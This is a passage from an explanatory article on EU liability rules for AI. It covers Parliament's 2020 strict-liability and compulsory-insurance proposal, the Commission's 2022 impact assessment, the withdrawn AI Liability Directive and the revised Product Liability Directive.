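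Like the 2019 expert group, Faure and Li worried that compulsory insurance could keep a useful technology off the market. If the law accepts only insurance, they wrote, insurers become the "de facto licensors of AI". They recommended accepting other proof that an operator could pay, such as bank guarantees, bonds, the operator's own reserves, or a pool in which similar businesses share their losses. Shipowners have such pools for oil pollution, and BP paid for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill without outside insurance. EU law on the underground storage of carbon dioxide already allows several forms of security.

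Their criticism that Parliament considered only insurance is slightly unfair, because Article 4(4) accepts voluntary corporate insurance funds, and a court might have read that phrase generously. But a start-up would be unlikely to have such a fund, and the article does not mention guarantees or bonds. A wider choice would have served Parliament's aims better, provided an authority checked that the money was available.

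Caps make insurance easier to sell and protect careful operators from ruin after an accident they could not have prevented. They also leave the most seriously injured victims without full compensation and give operators less reason to prevent losses above the cap. Recital 5 says victims should have a right to "full compensation", which is hard to reconcile with Article 5. The cap has no exception for careless operators. Article 2(3) preserves claims based on contracts or product liability, among others, but does not mention ordinary negligence claims. An injured passenger could perhaps have sued the shuttle company under their contract for losses above the cap, but a pedestrian would have had no contract to rely on.

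Faure and Li pointed out that legislators can limit compulsory insurance without limiting liability. In the shuttle example, the company might have to insure itself for €10 million but remain liable for all €18 million. A wealthy company would pay the remaining €8 million itself. A small one would go bankrupt, but its victims would be no worse off than under a €10 million cap. This seems fairer to victims than Parliament's solution. But one bad accident could bankrupt a blameless small company, and Parliament had promised to protect small businesses and start-ups.

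Neither Voss nor Parliament wanted EU public money to fill the gaps. Voss thought it would burden taxpayers unnecessarily. Both texts instead encouraged member states to create special funds for a limited time in exceptional cases, and Voss gave the example of a large terrorist attack. If the €2 million cap applied to all victims together, the shuttle victims would be €16 million short, and such a fund could pay the difference. But the recital only encourages governments to act, so it gives victims no right to the money. The compensation fund that the 2019 expert group recommended would have been more dependable.

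Insurers still faced difficulties after the EU chose other liability rules. *The insurability of AI-related risks* (2025), published in *The Geneva Papers on Risk and Insurance*, found that the new EU legislation could make AI risks harder to foresee because it adds uncertainty about the law and about causation.

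## What the Commission proposed instead, and what is law now

On 28 September 2022, nearly two years after Parliament's vote, the Commission proposed two directives. The first, the AI Liability Directive (European Commission, *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022), would have helped victims prove fault-based claims. The second was to replace the 1985 Product Liability Directive. Neither made operators strictly liable for high-risk AI or required them to buy insurance. The EU adopted the new product liability rules in 2024, but the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive in 2025.

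### Why the Commission put off strict liability

The Commission had worked out its own version of Parliament's idea before setting it aside. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) compared three options:

- Option 1 would make fault-based claims easier to prove.
- Option 2 would do the same and add strict liability for professional operators of certain dangerous AI systems, possibly with compulsory insurance.
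- Option 3 would start with option 1 and reconsider strict liability and insurance in a later review.

Option 2 was in some ways better than Parliament's draft. It left out consumers, so private owners would not have had to keep up with changes to a list of high-risk systems. If insurance was compulsory, victims could have claimed directly from the operator's insurer. Like Parliament, the Commission would have listed the systems in an annex. It thought autonomous vehicles and drones might qualify, while a stationary robot in a closed area probably would not.

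Officials scored the options on six criteria. Options 1 and 3 each received 24 points. Option 2 received 21, losing one point each for legal certainty, coherence with existing law, and proportionality. Such a small gap depends heavily on the officials' judgement. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, had told them to revise their analysis of option 2 "in a manner that justifies why it is not the preferred option", evidently because it thought the earlier draft had not done so.

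The Commission mainly argued that it was too early for strict liability. Most of the AI systems it would cover were not yet on the market, and no court had decided a case involving the problems the Commission wanted to solve. The Commission therefore found it hard to define the systems precisely, but a company has to know whether it needs insurance before it starts operating. The Commission also thought that making claims easier to prove might be enough. The argument that it was too early is reasonable, and Parliament's empty annex supports it.

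The Commission also doubted that strict liability was politically feasible, because national traditions in accident law differ so much. Governments had not yet taken clear positions, so this was a prediction. The Commission raised the same concern about coherence as Wendehorst, that an operator might be strictly liable for an AI system but not for a conventional machine that did the same job.

A public consultation between October 2021 and January 2022 drew 233 responses to its questions on AI. It asked about two kinds of EU strict liability. One would set minimum rules that countries could make stricter, and the other, full harmonisation, would set the same rules in every EU country.

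| Respondents | Minimum rules | Full harmonisation |
|---|---|---|
| EU citizens | 47 of 88 in favour | 68 of 88 in favour |
| Consumer organisations | 4 of 7 in favour | None in favour |
| Businesses | 12 of 84 in favour, 59 against | 28 of 84 in favour, 35 against |

Citizens, campaign groups and research institutions also tended to favour compulsory insurance. Some businesses replied that AI was no more dangerous than other technologies, while others said that national rules were sufficient or that legislation would be premature. Almost all the nine small and medium-sized companies that responded individually supported strict liability, although nine companies are too few to represent the sector.

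The Commission treated business opposition inconsistently. When it discussed easing the burden of proof, it wrote that potential defendants' interest in preserving gaps in compensation "should not define public policy". Yet it cited most businesses' opposition as a reason to postpone strict liability.

Cost was probably not the main obstacle. The European Commission estimated that option 2 with compulsory insurance would add between €12.4 million and €37.6 million a year to liability insurance premiums across the EU, and that its preferred option would add between €5.4 million and €16.1 million. Businesses and individuals already paid more than €42 billion a year for liability insurance, so even the highest estimate was less than 0.1 per cent of that. Option 2 would save victims about €2,500 per case on proving their claims, and the preferred option about €2,000. All these figures rest on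 assumptions, because there was so little experience with the technology.

The consultancy Deloitte, which wrote the economic study behind the assessment, recommended two options that both combined easier proof with strict liability. It did not separately assess easier proof alone, which the Commission went on to propose. The Commission argued that the study was still relevant because most of the benefit would come from clearer and more uniform law, and strict liability would cover only a few technologies. That may be true, but the study gave no reason to prefer the weaker option.

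The Commission also rejected Parliament's presumption of fault for systems outside the high-risk list. It wanted victims of AI to have the same protection as victims of other technologies, and thought a presumption of fault would give them greater protection. Of the 86 businesses that answered a question about shifting the burden of proof, 54 opposed it.

Officials preferred option 3 to option 1 partly because it at least acknowledged Parliament's request. In substance, the two were identical until the review.

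### What the AI Liability Directive would have done

Article 3 of the proposed directive would have allowed courts to order companies to disclose evidence about an AI system suspected of causing harm. Someone considering a claim would first have had to ask the company for the evidence and be refused. They would also have needed enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court could order only necessary and proportionate disclosure, and it could protect trade secrets. If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would presume the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove, though the defendant could rebut this presumption.

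This would have helped the victim in the earlier smoke detector example. But it applied only to high-risk systems as the AI Act defines them, because the Act requires companies to keep records about those systems. As a result, it did not cover some of the machines Voss had in mind. The Commission's impact assessment gave autonomous drones as an example of systems that can cause harm but fall outside the Act's requirements.

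Article 4 dealt with causation. Suppose a company sends a delivery robot outside the area in which it is allowed to operate, and the robot hits a pedestrian there. The pedestrian can prove the company's mistake, but perhaps not that this mistake made the robot swerve. Under Article 4, the court would presume the connection if:

- the company had breached a duty directly intended to prevent this kind of harm,
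- the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the robot's behaviour, and
- the pedestrian proved that the robot's behaviour caused the injury.

The company could rebut the presumption by showing that its mistake could not have caused the accident. The presumption would not apply if the company had merely failed to register the robot with an authority, because registration does not affect how a robot moves.

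Under the proposal, the presumption would apply to a system that was not high-risk only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. If the system was high-risk, the defendant could avoid the presumption by showing that the victim had reasonable access to sufficient evidence and expertise. A claim against the provider of a high-risk system had to rest on specific breaches of the AI Act, such as poor training data or weak cybersecurity. Private owners would face the presumption only if they had materially interfered with the system's operation, or had failed to set its operating conditions when required and able to do so.

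The more serious weakness was that victims still had to prove fault, unless the defendant had disobeyed a disclosure order. If the malfunctioning factory robot from the earlier example ran into a passer-by and nobody at the factory had been careless, there would be no fault to connect to the accident, and Article 4 would not have helped. Voss had wanted strict liability for people in this position.

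In other respects the directive was broader than Parliament's draft. Victims could have used it against anyone at fault, including developers, and for any harm that national law compensates. A job applicant who suffered discrimination by recruitment software might have benefited even without a financial loss. But it did not cover cases where the AI system only advised a person who then made the decision.

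The Commission left compensation amounts, time limits and recourse between defendants to national law. Parliament had asked it to consider harmonising compensation for immaterial harm, but the Commission declined, finding that national rules varied widely and that the question was not specific to AI.

Strict liability remained only in Article 5, which would have required the European Commission to review the directive within five years of the deadline for transposing it into national law. That deadline was two years after the directive entered into force, so the Commission might not have reconsidered strict liability for seven years. The review would have considered strict liability for operators of certain AI systems and the need for insurance. In the meantime, the Commission planned to collect data on accidents, which would also have given insurers some of the claims history they lacked.

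### The revised Product Liability Directive

Parliament had more success with its request to revise the 1985 directive. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)495* (2022) justified the revision by citing significant changes since 1985 in how companies make, distribute and operate products. The result, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to transpose it. The 1985 directive continues to govern older products, so both sets of rules will matter for years.

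The new directive settles an old question by defining software as a product, whether it is built into a machine or supplied on its own. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. The directive also treats some digital services as components, such as the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. It therefore covers many of the companies that Parliament called backend operators, but they are liable only if a defect caused the harm.

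Victims can sue the manufacturer of the product and the manufacturer of a defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, they can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, they can sue the company that stores and ships the product. Distributors and some online platforms can be liable if they do not identify a responsible company in time. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also counts as a manufacturer.

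The 1985 directive largely did not cover what happened after a product left the factory. Under the new directive, manufacturers remain responsible for defects caused by software updates, or by a lack of safety updates, as long as the updates are within their control. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety.

Victims still have to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, but courts can order the defendant to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible. A court will presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the victim may need to show only that the product was probably defective or that the defect probably caused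 the damage. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It excludes damage to property used only for business. It also removes the old €500 threshold and the member states' option to cap a producer's total liability. Claims generally expire ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. Parliament had wanted 30 years for injuries.

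| | Parliament's 2020 draft | Proposed AI Liability Directive | Revised Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Operators | Anyone at fault | Manufacturers and some other suppliers |
| Is a careful defendant liable? | Yes, for listed systems | No | Yes, if the product is defective |
| Help with proof | Presumption of fault for unlisted systems | Disclosure and presumed causation | Disclosure and presumed defect or causation |
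| Compulsory insurance | Yes, for listed systems | Left to a later review | No |
| EU cap on compensation | Yes | No | No |

Suppose the automated shuttle from the earlier example reaches the market in 2027 and crashes, injuring 12 people who lose €18 million between them. They can sue the manufacturer, and the software supplier if its component was defective. They have to prove their injuries, a defect and the causal link, but if the shuttle drove off a clear road in normal use, the court will presume the defect. They can recover the full €18 million if the defendants can pay. The shuttle's operator is liable under the directive only if it also counts as a manufacturer. Any other claim against it depends on national law, and in most member states strict liability for motor vehicles would probably apply. If a delivery robot outside those rules had caused the same injuries, the victims might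 have to prove that its operator was careless.

### The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

Parliament also put Voss in charge of the AI Liability Directive. According to Parliament's tracking page, *AI liability directive*, members suspended work until the EU had adopted the AI Act. In July 2024 the Commission sent a revised text, *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), to bring the draft into line with the final Act.

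On 19 September 2024, Parliament's research service published a study that the Legal Affairs Committee had requested. The study recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and software, and considered a mixture of fault-based and strict liability. It also suggested replacing the directive with a regulation on software liability, which would apply directly in every member state.

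Members of Parliament disagreed about the proposed directive. On 28 January 2025 the Internal Market Committee held its first exchange on it, which Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* called "rather lively". On 11 February the Commission adopted its 2025 work programme, in which it announced that it would withdraw the proposal, giving the reason as "No foreseeable agreement".

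Voss called the decision a "strategic mistake". The IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* noted that the technology industry had been pushing for simpler regulation. This pressure may well have influenced the Commission, but the Commission cited the lack of agreement as its reason.

The evidence for that reason is mixed. Neither Parliament nor the Council had voted. Voss planned to publish his draft report in June 2025, with a plenary vote to follow in February 2026. Poland, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2025, had expressed interest in continuing. But in May 2025 the Internal Market Committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, and asked the Legal Affairs Committee to propose rejecting it. So the Commission was right that Parliament was divided, even though members had voted overwhelmingly for much stricter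 rules in 2020.

In July 2025, after the Commission had announced the withdrawal but before it became formal, Parliament published Bertolini's second study. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems* reports his conclusion that neither the revised Product Liability Directive nor the AI Liability Directive dealt adequately with high-risk systems. He called for a separate strict liability regime based on the AI Act's definition of high risk. That would make another list unnecessary, but it would be open to Wendehorst's objection that the Act's categories are a poor guide to which machines are dangerous enough for strict liability.

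The EU's Official Journal published the formal withdrawal on 6 October 2025. Members of the Legal Affairs Committee considered challenging it in court but rejected the idea on 3 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.
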